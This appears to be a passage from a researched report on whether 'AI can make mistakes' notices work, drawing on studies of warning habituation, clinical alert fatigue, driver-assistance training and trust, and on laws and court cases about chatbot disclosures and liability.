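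The scanner experiment showed people 160 warnings in half an hour, far more than anyone sees at work, and it could not test whether people would obey them. The same team therefore ran a three-week experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Every weekday, the students chose three of ten apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built, installed them and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They randomly assigned each student to see either a warning that always looked the same or one that changed its look every time.

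At the start, both groups of students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group that saw the same warning each time refused 55%, and the group that saw a changing warning refused 76%. Varying the design therefore prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

In the researchers' statistical model, each warning a student saw lowered the odds of refusing the next risky app by about 2.7% if the design stayed the same, and by about 1.2% if it changed. The average student saw about 71 warnings, so these small drops add up. An employee who reads 30 chatbot answers a day, each with a footer, would pass 71 footers on her third day. Her response may fade at a different rate because she would see them much closer together.

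Ignoring a chatbot footer is also less harmful than ignoring these warnings, because the footer's text is the same every time. The students had to read each warning because the permissions changed from app to app. An employee who remembers the footer loses nothing by not rereading it, as long as she still checks the answers that matter.

Vance and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings were empty. The researchers point out that both groups had this experience, yet the group with the changing warning kept refusing most risky apps. This is a good argument that habituation explains the 21-point gap between the groups, but it doesn't explain why refusals also fell by 11 points among students whose warning kept changing. That fall could be partly due to students discounting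 the warnings. Nearly two-thirds of warnings listed only harmless permissions, so students had plenty of practice at clicking past warnings.

People may also have learned to ignore warnings while using other products. Vance and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and more than half of those blamed the warnings they saw every day. An employee who opens the HR chatbot for the first time has probably seen ChatGPT's footer hundreds of times, so she may already be used to notices like the HR department's.

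### When the warning is usually needless

Suppose the HR chatbot gets two answers in 100 wrong and shows its notice under every answer, so 98 of every 100 notices appear under a correct one. Now suppose it instead shows a cue on only ten of the 100 answers, one of which is wrong. The table compares the two designs, assuming that employees check every marked answer and that each check takes three minutes.

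| | Notice on all 100 answers | Cue on 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that carry a warning | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Warnings that point to a wrong answer | 2% | 10% |
| Checks for each error found | 50 | 10 |
| Time for each error found | 150 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Chance that the first 20 checks find nothing | 67% | 12% |

The last row shows how a conscientious employee learns to ignore the notice. If she obeys it 20 times, she has a two-in-three chance of finding no mistakes. When every answer carries the notice, checking them all saves her time only if the average error would waste more than 150 minutes. Booking five days of leave that she doesn't have would probably waste more time than that, but going to the canteen at the wrong time wouldn't.

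The cue makes checking five times as efficient, but it leaves one of the two errors unmarked. Employees will catch more errors with the cue than with the notice only if they check marked answers more than twice as often as they would check answers under the notice.

People ignore some browser warnings more than others. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues report in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that users of Google's Chrome browser ignored about a fifth of its warnings about malicious software. But usage data from 2013 show that they ignored 70.2% of the warnings that appear when Chrome can't confirm a website's identity. These warnings can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, or that the site's owner set the site up incorrectly. Around that time, a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered such false warnings.

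Chrome users also clicked past the most common kind of identity warning more often and faster than the others. When the browser did not trust the organisation that had vouched for the site (56% of identity warnings), users continued 81.8% of the time, and about half of them clicked within 1.7 seconds. When the site's certificate had expired (17.6% of identity warnings), they continued 57.4% of the time and took about a second longer. This fits both habituation and discounting. However, the warnings appeared on different sites, and some users may have known that a site they visited every day was safe.

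Hospitals have had the same trouble with prescribing software, which warns doctors when a drug may clash with a patient's allergies or other medicines. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts.

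Doctors were often right to override alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, between the 2% and 10% in the table above. They chose the 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure for all alerts was probably higher. In Poly and colleagues' review, the share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

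An override also doesn't prove that a doctor ignored the alert, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons for overriding were "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%) and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%). These doctors said they would follow the alert's advice, though the figures don't show whether they did. A company could likewise misjudge a notice's effect by counting how many employees close it.

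*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that clinicians who come to override alerts automatically can miss the rare one that would prevent harm.

### Too many warnings or too many weeks?

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate two explanations for these overrides. If clinicians get used to an alert, they should respond to it less as the months pass. If they have too many alerts to sort through, they should respond less when they receive more of them, especially uninformative ones. The researchers studied about 1.27 million reminders, such as those about vaccines and cancer screening, that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years.

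The number of reminders affected clinicians' responses more than the passing of time. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders. Responses to six new reminders, tracked from their launch, did not decline over time.

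This result doesn't rule out habituation. The six reminders covered only 46 clinicians in total, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The 30% figure compares clinicians with each other, and those who get more reminders may differ in other ways, such as having sicker patients. Reminders about a new patient also contain some new information, unlike a footer.

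Still, the finding is a reason not to show several notices at once. If it held for chatbots, a user who saw three warnings with an answer (such as a footer, a hedge and a "not legal advice" line) would be about half as likely to act on any one of them as a user who saw only one (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

### Forgetting failures that never happen

People can also forget a warning's content when they don't see it often enough. The main evidence is Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, which studied drivers learning to use adaptive cruise control. Beggiato and Krems published its simulator experiment in 2013.

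In that experiment, 51 drivers drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks. One group read a correct description of the cruise control, another read one that left out its problems, and a third read one that included problems that never occurred on the route. All drivers could also do an optional visual task while driving. Drivers who expect trouble should do less of the task, so the researchers used it to measure alertness.

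Drivers given a correct description of the system slowed down on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers given an idealised description did so only after they had experienced the problem. Drivers who had read about problems that never occurred gradually stopped including them in their understanding of the system, and were already less alert to them by the second drive.

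That last result may not show forgetting, because the problems did not exist and drivers who stopped expecting them were right. An on-road study in the same thesis is more convincing because its drivers read about real limitations in the owner's manual. They drove the same route ten times over two months, and the limitations they did not encounter also tended to fade from memory. But the study had only 15 drivers.

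Experience with a system doesn't reliably fill these gaps. *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022), a fact sheet from the American motoring organisation AAA, reports on drivers followed for six months. Drivers who started with good knowledge of their car's systems improved, but those who started with little knowledge did not, and some understood the systems less well at the end.

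People may learn more about a system's limits when they run into them. In a simulator study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), one group of drivers encountered only routine problems with cruise control over four sessions, while another also encountered rare ones. *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*, by Goldin, reports that both groups' understanding improved, but the second group understood the system better. This is compatible with Beggiato's results, since drivers can learn how a system usually works while forgetting limits they never run into.

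As a chatbot improves, its users see fewer errors. If the HR chatbot gives the wrong carry-over limit once in 50 answers, and an employee asks about it twice a year, she will probably never see the error. For this reason, Beggiato recommends periodically reminding users of a system's limitations. A reminder each December, when employees think about their remaining leave, would do this without adding to the footers they see every day.

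### Which kind of wording wears out sooner?

Anderson, Vance and their colleagues varied how warnings looked but did not compare wording about the system with wording about the user's task. Their experiments therefore can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" or "Check the policy before you apply" would be more effective after a month, but theories of habituation, discounting and forgetting each suggest an answer.

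In Vance and colleagues' theory of habituation, people compare what they see with what they have seen before, and pay less attention when the two are alike. If so, people should stop noticing both sentences at about the same rate, because each looks identical every time. They should keep noticing an instruction for longer if it changes with the question, such as "Check the leave policy" under one answer and "Check your payslip" under another.

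Discounting should affect a general instruction more than a description. "AI can make mistakes" remains true however many correct answers the employee sees, but the checking called for by "Check important info" turns out to be unnecessary 98 times in 100. So people may stop following the instruction while still agreeing with the description. This gives the description little advantage, because people can agree with it without doing anything.

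Users will probably remember an instruction longer than a description of the chatbot's weak areas. An employee who checks the policy whenever she books leave practises the instruction each time, even if the chatbot is right, but she practises her knowledge of its weak areas only when it fails. DeGuzman's drivers also got little practice, since few of them met any of the limits they had learned about.

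Users should keep noticing an instruction longest when it is tied to one decision, like "Check the policy before you apply", because it asks for a check only when an error would be serious, so fewer checks feel wasted. This is a prediction from theory. Users could well stop noticing a vague "Check important info" on every answer sooner than a plain description of the AI's limitations.

### What the remedies cost

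Changing a notice's appearance takes almost none of the reader's time and has the best experimental support of any remedy. But a jiggling footer would annoy someone who sees it 30 times a day. Vance and colleagues' trial also lasted only three weeks, and the changing warnings still lost some of their effect. The European Union applies the same idea more slowly to cigarette packs, requiring manufacturers to rotate three sets of picture warnings, one set a year.

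Users may miss a change in a notice's wording if the notice looks the same as before. Vance and colleagues describe an online experiment in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its content changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. If the HR department updates its footer because a new model has a new weakness, most regular users may miss the new sentence unless the footer also looks different.

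Showing a warning less often saves the reader time and should reduce both habituation and discounting. Kelley and colleagues also advise against vague, repeated notices. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) describes a rare alert that clinicians kept accepting. It concerns painkillers such as ibuprofen and appears only for patients whose genes make them slow to break down the drug. It appeared 2,361 times between 2020 and 2024, and clinicians accepted it 60% to 66% of the time each year, with no significant change.

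Relevance seems to have mattered even more than rarity. When the patient had no earlier record of taking such a painkiller, clinicians accepted 912 of 949 alerts, or 96%. When the patient had such a record, clinicians accepted 40%, perhaps because the drug had caused no trouble before. The study didn't compare the alert with a more frequent version, so we can't be sure that rarity kept the response steady. Rare warnings also miss some errors, and a deployer can't make warnings rare without knowing which answers are risky.

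A warning can also appear when the user makes the decision. Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. One explained that updating a patient's resuscitation status "right then is not a priority". A chatbot footer has the same problem because it appears while the employee is reading, not while she is booking.

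The HR department could put "Check the carry-over limit in the leave policy" on the booking form instead of in a footer under every chatbot answer. An employee who reads 30 answers a day would see about 6,900 footers in a working year of 230 days. If she books leave six times that year, she would see the line on the form six times. Someone has to add it to the booking system, though, and it won't help employees who act on the chatbot's answer without filling in a form.

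The most intrusive remedy is to require an action before the user can continue, but extra clicks alone achieve little. In the 2013 browser data, Chrome's malware warnings took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet users dismissed 23.2% of Chrome's and only 7.2% of Firefox's. Getting past a Firefox identity warning took three clicks, and 84% of users who made the first two also made the third. People seem to decide once whether to continue, then make as many clicks as that requires.

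Making the safe choice easier to see worked better. When Google redesigned Chrome's identity warning to make the recommended action stand out, the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. A booking form could do the same with a large "Open the leave policy" button beside a small "Continue" link.

Some hospitals require doctors to justify overriding a serious alert. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) lists this among remedies that single-site studies have found feasible. Poly and colleagues think alerts that stop a doctor from continuing could reduce inappropriate overrides, but only if hospitals use them judiciously. Giving a reason can also become a habit, especially when a doctor can pick "Will Monitor as Recommended" from a list in a second.

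The total time employees spend on a required action depends mostly on how often the company demands it. Ticking a box under every answer, at three seconds each, would take an employee who reads 30 answers a day almost six hours a year, and she would soon do it without thinking. Entering the carry-over limit from the policy on a booking form might take her three minutes, or 18 minutes a year for six bookings, but she could still copy the chatbot's figure into the form.

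## What does admitting limitations do to trust?

An employee who reads "AI can make mistakes" under a chatbot's answers might trust the chatbot less because the notice reminds her of its errors. She might trust it as much as before because she already knew that, or more because admitting a fault looks honest. Researchers have found evidence for all three results, although the evidence that admitting faults raises trust is thin. They have also found that people's trust can change while their beliefs or decisions stay the same, and that their beliefs or decisions can change while their trust stays the same.

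### No change

In a study of 594 people, Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024, *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*) found that telling people beforehand about a chatbot's errors did not affect their trust in it, but an authoritative style of answering increased their trust. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026, *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*) take this as a sign that designers could adjust trust through a chatbot's style. They also cite studies in which more assertive answers changed how often people thought the AI was wrong.

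The HR chatbot could answer "You can carry over ten days" or "I think the limit is ten days, but it may have changed this year" above the same footer. Employees read the answer closely because it is what they came for, so its tone probably affects them more than the footer does. Deployers can usually set the tone in the model's standing instructions. But a chatbot that sounds unsure in every answer has the same problem as a static notice, because its doubt doesn't help employees identify which answers are wrong.

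Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's footer in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. American adults read a one-sided article, generated with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. Some then saw the footer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with statements about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information. The footer made no significant difference to either.

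The evidence that the footer did nothing is stronger for people's beliefs than for their trust. Spearing and colleagues calculated that the results fitted "no effect" better than "some effect" by 5.8 to one for the article's influence on beliefs but by only 1.6 to one for trust, so the footer may have changed trust a little.

Finding no effect on trust makes sense if people already know what is in the notice, as most people in Kelley and colleagues' survey did.

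### Lower trust, same beliefs

Spearing and colleagues also tested longer texts in two experiments with 1,223 people in total. One text, which people read before the article, explained that AI systems reproduce human biases and invent facts. It had 174 words in the first experiment and 301 in the second. Another text, of 169 words, praised the knowledge AI systems draw on and the safeguards companies build into them. The second experiment used a new article with invented experts and statistics. Some people then read a 77-word correction that called the article misleading and listed criticisms of the theory.

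| What people read besides the article | Trust in AI-generated information | Influence of the article |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's footer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Text praising AI | No clear change | No clear change |
| Text on AI's faults | Lower | No clear change |
| Correction | No clear change | Lower |
| Text on AI's faults and correction | Lower | Lower than with either alone |

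The text on AI's faults changed people's opinion of AI, and the correction changed their beliefs about economics, but neither clearly changed both. Only people who read both texts had beliefs that did not differ significantly from those of people who had never seen the misleading article.

Spearing and colleagues suspect that people who had read about AI's faults became warier but didn't know enough economics to see which arguments were wrong. An employee could have the same problem with the HR chatbot. After reading a page about how AI invents facts, she may doubt the chatbot in general but still have no other figure to check its "ten days" against.

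The text on AI's faults may still have had a small effect on beliefs. In the second experiment, it reduced the article's influence by 0.25 standard deviations (p = .071), compared with 0.36 for the correction, and the two effects did not differ significantly. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment would miss a real effect of 0.25 more than half the time.

Another experiment makes a small effect more plausible. *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* tested how people responded to a misleading AI-generated article about nanoparticles in sunscreen. First reading an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead lowered people's trust in such information and the article's influence on their beliefs. Both effects were larger when people also did an educational activity, though the article still had some influence. This fits the earlier finding that driver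 training works better with practice. A footer is much shorter than either kind of explanation.

A company can't correct a wrong answer while the employee is reading it, because it doesn't yet know the answer is wrong, but it can send a correction later. If the HR department discovers that the chatbot has been quoting the wrong limit, it could write to everyone who asked about carry-over: "The chatbot may have told you that you can carry over ten days. The limit is five." Spearing and colleagues' evidence suggests that this would do more to correct employees' beliefs than a new general warning, even if it didn't change how much they trust the chatbot.

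Trust can also fall when a chatbot gives sensible advice. Degachi and colleagues describe research in which users were less likely to call an AI agent competent if its recommendations referred to health professionals at a local hospital. "Ask HR if you are unsure" may similarly make the HR chatbot look less capable, even when asking HR is the right thing to do. A company that judged its notice by users' trust in the chatbot might delete that sentence, even though it is the most useful one in the notice.

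### Higher trust

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked students at Cameron University to look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of the countryside, with help from an automated aid. The students first thought the aid was reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

Students who were told why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

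An explanation can therefore help users if the system is otherwise reliable and harm them if it isn't. Suppose the HR department writes, "The chatbot sometimes quotes last year's limit because the old policy is still in its files." An employee who sees a wrong limit may treat it as a known fault and keep using the chatbot for questions it answers well. Without the explanation, she might abandon the chatbot, much as some patients seem to give up useful drugs after a boxed warning. But if the chatbot is also unreliable on sick pay, the explanation could make her trust those answers too much.

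The students' trust may have risen because they understood why the errors happened, rather than because they admired the designers' honesty. A footer such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't explain why errors happen, so this experiment is weak evidence that a footer would raise trust.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing candour itself in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They showed 418 British adults 15 AI predictions of whether a mole was cancerous. Each prediction came with a cancer score, a reliability score, and a heat map of the parts of the photo that influenced it. Before starting, people received different amounts of information about the AI. The most candid version showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction for the same mole.

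| What people saw beforehand | Average trust in each prediction, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No example predictions | 66.8 |
| Two confident predictions | 69.8 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71.3 |
| One of each | 71.2 |
| One of each, and the effect of altering the photo | 73.1 |

People who had seen that a slight rotation could change the AI's answer trusted it most. However, only the difference between the first and last rows is statistically significant, and most of it appears as soon as people see any examples. Showing people the AI's weakness added about two points to "one of each", which could easily be chance. So the extra trust may have come from seeing how the system works, and candour may have contributed little. Still, disclosing a specific weakness did not make people trust the AI less, which gives some reassurance to companies that fear doing so.

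Some people may read a notice about AI limitations as a sign of honesty. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI, with or without a disclaimer. One respondent commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Todkar calls this a "transparency paradox", but the evidence for it comes from open comments, not the trust ratings, and most respondents were highly educated. The survey therefore doesn't show how common this reaction is.

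### What surrounds the notice

Users form their impression of a chatbot not only from its notice but also from its name, the email that announced it and the way colleagues talk about it. The experiment with "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist" shows how much these other sources can matter, because the names were not the only difference in what the two groups of drivers saw.

The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) compared two versions of training materials. The AutonoDrive version emphasised what the system could do and how convenient it was, while the DriveAssist version emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Neither contained false information. After the training, the 90 drivers drove about 31 miles on a motorway in a Cadillac with the real system, Super Cruise.

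Drivers in the AutonoDrive group kept their hands off the wheel for longer. They were also more likely to believe that the car would detect a construction worker in the road, and more willing to do things like talk on a mobile phone while using the system. When the system switched off unexpectedly, they were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond, long enough for a car at 60 miles an hour to travel about 130 metres.

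The researchers changed the name and the emphasis together, so the experiment can't show how much the name contributed. It does show that an accurate statement of a system's limits can fail when the material around it gives a different impression. If the HR department announces its chatbot as "instant answers to all your leave questions", a footer asking employees to check the policy will have to counter the impression that the chatbot is enough.

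This seems to conflict with Spearing and colleagues' finding that 169 words in praise of AI did not raise trust. Familiarity may explain the difference. The drivers had never used such a system, so most of what they knew about it came from the training, whereas Americans reading about ChatGPT already had an opinion. If so, a company has the most influence over trust when it introduces a new tool, before employees have made up their minds.

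### Hearing about errors and seeing them

Employees also learn about a chatbot from its answers, but that experience may not correct a poor introduction. In the AAA Foundation's experiment, many of the differences between the two groups' beliefs persisted after the drive, and some grew. Most motorway miles go smoothly, so a driver who expects too much of the system may see nothing to change her mind.

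Ventura and colleagues tried to compare how trust is affected by what people hear about a system and by what they experience with it. They divided the participants among five sets of 15 predictions, which differed in how often the AI was right, and measured how closely each person's trust matched the AI's performance. The set of predictions accounted for about 31% of the variation in this match, and the information people had received beforehand added only about 3%. They conclude that the cases people encounter matter more than what they learn in advance.

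That comparison exaggerates the influence of experience. Most of the performance measures came from the set of predictions, so the match between trust and performance would differ between sets even if everyone gave the same trust ratings. For the trust ratings alone, the set and the information accounted for similar shares of the variation, 6.4% and 5.4%.

The participants also never learned which predictions were wrong, and had to guess the quality of the predictions from scores and heat maps. This probably helps explain why their trust did not come closer to the AI's actual performance over the 15 cases. Dzindolet and colleagues' students did see errors, and overreacted to them. But people can also learn from seeing errors, as they did in the AAA Foundation's later simulator study.

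Chatbot users are usually in the same position as Ventura and colleagues' participants. An employee who reads "ten days" and doesn't check can't tell that the answer is wrong. Months of use may then raise her trust without teaching her anything about the chatbot's accuracy. A company could make a few errors visible, for instance by showing new staff a wrong answer next to the correct paragraph of the policy. It should include some right answers too, so that employees don't dismiss the whole chatbot as the students did with the aid.

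### Why a trust rating is a poor test of a notice

A trust question is easy to add to a survey, so it is a natural way to test a notice. Trust matters to behaviour. In the AAA Foundation's experiment, the more confident drivers took more risks. But Lee and See (2004) write in *Trust in Automation* that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". Spearing and colleagues' correction changed beliefs without changing trust in AI, and DeGuzman's responsibility video changed driving without a clear change in trust.

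Even an accurate trust rating doesn't show whether a notice has helped. In an invented example, the HR chatbot answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly, and the company tries two notices. A good decision here means following a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| | No notice | Notice A | Notice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Right answers followed, out of 90 | 85 | 68 | 84 |
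| Wrong answers followed, out of 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Good decisions, out of 100 | 86 | 71 | 90 |

A tester who wanted employees to be more careful would pick notice A because it lowers trust, but it would lead to the worst decisions of the three. Notice B prevents more than half of the mistakes, yet a tester who wanted to protect the chatbot's reputation would see no difference between it and no notice. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews research on matching trust to what a system can do, and finds that the way studies measure this match often limits what anyone can conclude from them.

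People also have trouble reporting the specific thing a trust question asks about. Ventura and colleagues' participants separately rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy, but the three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between .87 and .93. Todkar asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. The average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer at the end of the text and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer, so some people apparently reported being influenced by a disclaimer they hadn't been shown.

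A trust rating depends partly on the person giving it. On Ventura and colleagues' general trust questionnaire, people who had seen the AI's weakness initially seemed to trust it more than people who had seen no examples. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for factors such as each person's general tendency to trust automated systems. A company that tests two notices on separate groups of 20 employees could easily mistake the influence of a few trusting people in one group for an effect of the wording.

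The wording of the trust question also affects the result. In the same study, ratings of individual predictions still differed between those two groups after the same adjustment. A good notice should reduce trust in answers about carry-over limits without reducing trust in answers about office opening hours. A general question can't show this pattern because it averages over everything the system does. A company that wants to ask about trust should therefore ask about particular answers, some of them wrong, and record whether employees open the policy before they give a rating.

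## What does the law require a notice to say, and does a notice shift responsibility?

Companies write notices to help users, but also because some laws require them and because many companies hope a notice will protect them if someone sues.

Most laws on AI notices require companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, which is a separate duty from telling them where the machine fails. The notice "You are chatting with an AI" would be true even if the chatbot never made mistakes, so it doesn't tell users what to check. A notice that does, such as "Check the carry-over limit in the leave policy," would be useful even if a person had written the answer. The two duties are easy to confuse, partly because lawmakers hope that people who know they are talking to an AI will be more careful.

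### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act divides these duties between several articles, which bind different companies and have different start dates.

| Article | Who informs whom | What they must say | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider of a high-risk system informs deployers | How accurate the system is, its known limits, and the risks of foreseeable misuse | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
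| 26 | The deployer informs workers and people affected by decisions | That it is using a high-risk system | The same dates |
| 50(1) | The provider of an interactive system informs the people who use it | That they are interacting with an AI | 2 August 2026 |

Article 13 comes closest to requiring a limitation notice. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the company that sells a high-risk system to supply instructions that state its accuracy, the metrics used, and any known circumstances that could lower that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system works for particular groups of people. A good notice needs this information, but Article 13 requires the company to give it to the deployer.

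The deployer of a high-risk AI system doesn't have to pass on information about its accuracy to the public. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties, which include following the instructions, giving trained people the authority to oversee the system, and suspending its use if it appears dangerous. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. A job applicant may therefore learn that a high-risk system helped to assess her, but not how often it is wrong.

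These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July to delay them. They now apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

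Article 50 already applies, and a company that breaches it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as informing people. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, partly because the Commission wants to avoid "banner blindness", but reminders are likely to be necessary where people are more vulnerable or more easily misled, as with health or financial advice. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, and neither is "this system uses LLMs".

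The Commission says one purpose of this disclosure is to avoid overreliance, but that is optimistic. The New York lawyer who cited invented cases knew he was using ChatGPT but didn't know it could invent cases.

The holiday chatbot probably needs neither kind of notice under the Act. Answering questions about leave is not a listed high-risk use, and under the guidelines an internal HR assistant for properly trained, AI-literate staff needs no disclosure because the staff already know what it is. These articles would give the employee who reads "ten days" no legal right to a warning that the figure may be wrong.

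### Companion chatbots and messages from the clinic

American states have mostly legislated about *companion chatbots*, which hold continuing, human-like conversations with their users. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all 12 laws require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine start in 2027. Only Hawaii's law does not exempt chatbots that serve business purposes.

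The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires a clear and conspicuous notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. An earlier bill, also published by the New York State Senate, would have required fixed wording in bold capitals of at least 16 points, including a statement that the AI companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law lets companies choose and vary the wording, which matters because someone who chats every day will see the notice at least 365 times a year.

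California requires a similar notice when a reasonable person might otherwise believe the chatbot is human. According to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025), every three hours companies must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Platforms must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This last disclosure does concern a limitation, but a 15-year-old can't tell from it whether the chatbot is suitable for her.

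A different California law, Assembly Bill 3030, has covered health care since January 2025. When a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information, the message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay on screen throughout an online chat. The message must also explain how to reach a human at the clinic. These requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

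Assembly Bill 3030 is the most user-focused of these laws, because a patient who doubts a dosage instruction learns whom to call. But it doesn't require the clinic to admit that the message may be wrong.

### The bill that would have required "may be inaccurate"

New York nearly became the first state to require a notice about errors. After Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against state lawmakers in 2024, two of them introduced a bill. The final version, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have required every generative AI system to display a conspicuous notice that its outputs "may be inaccurate". Companies would have faced a penalty of up to $1,000 for each user and each instance without one. An employer whose 500 employees each opened an unlabelled chatbot once could have owed $500,000.

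The summary in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S934* (2025) describes a warning "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise the user" that outputs may be inaccurate or inappropriate. That standard would have required a company to consider whether users took the warning in. The final version dropped this more useful wording and required only a conspicuous display.

The Business Council's *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)*, a memo from a New York employers' group, objected that "may be inaccurate" was vague and made little sense for software that generates pictures. The group also wanted an exemption for internal chatbots. It suggested following a Colorado provision under which companies tell consumers that they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious. New York's notice would then have identified the system as AI instead of warning about its errors.

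Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she objected to a "one-size-fits-all approach" that would also have covered artistic work and might have violated free-speech protections. One sponsor, Clyde Vanel, hopes to negotiate a compromise in 2027.

The veto probably made little difference to users of the big chatbots, since most of those products already carry such a notice and the trials of general notices had weak results. It mattered more for users of smaller products, because the bill would also have required a notice on chatbots that companies build on someone else's model.

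### Two people who were told something false

Courts have begun to decide who pays when a chatbot is wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's website chatbot about fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But Air Canada did not give the discount after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page stating this policy.

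Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, and that he could have found the correct rule through the link. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on.

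The decision mentions no notice that the chatbot could be wrong, so the tribunal did not have to weigh one. The tribunal was not persuaded by a link straight to the right page, which helps users more than a footer saying "Check important info", though a company could still argue that such a footer makes reliance unreasonable. The decision is one small-claims ruling, and other courts don't have to follow it.

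A Georgia court considered disclaimers in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), and OpenAI won. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its summary falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link he gave it, and OpenAI warned users that the system could produce inaccurate information. Riehl had also seen it invent things before, and he found within about an hour and a half that the story was false.

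OpenAI's disclaimers were only part of the reason it won. The judge also found that OpenAI had not been at fault and that Walters could recover no damages. The statement that ChatGPT couldn't open the link was specific to that response, which made it far more informative than a footer.

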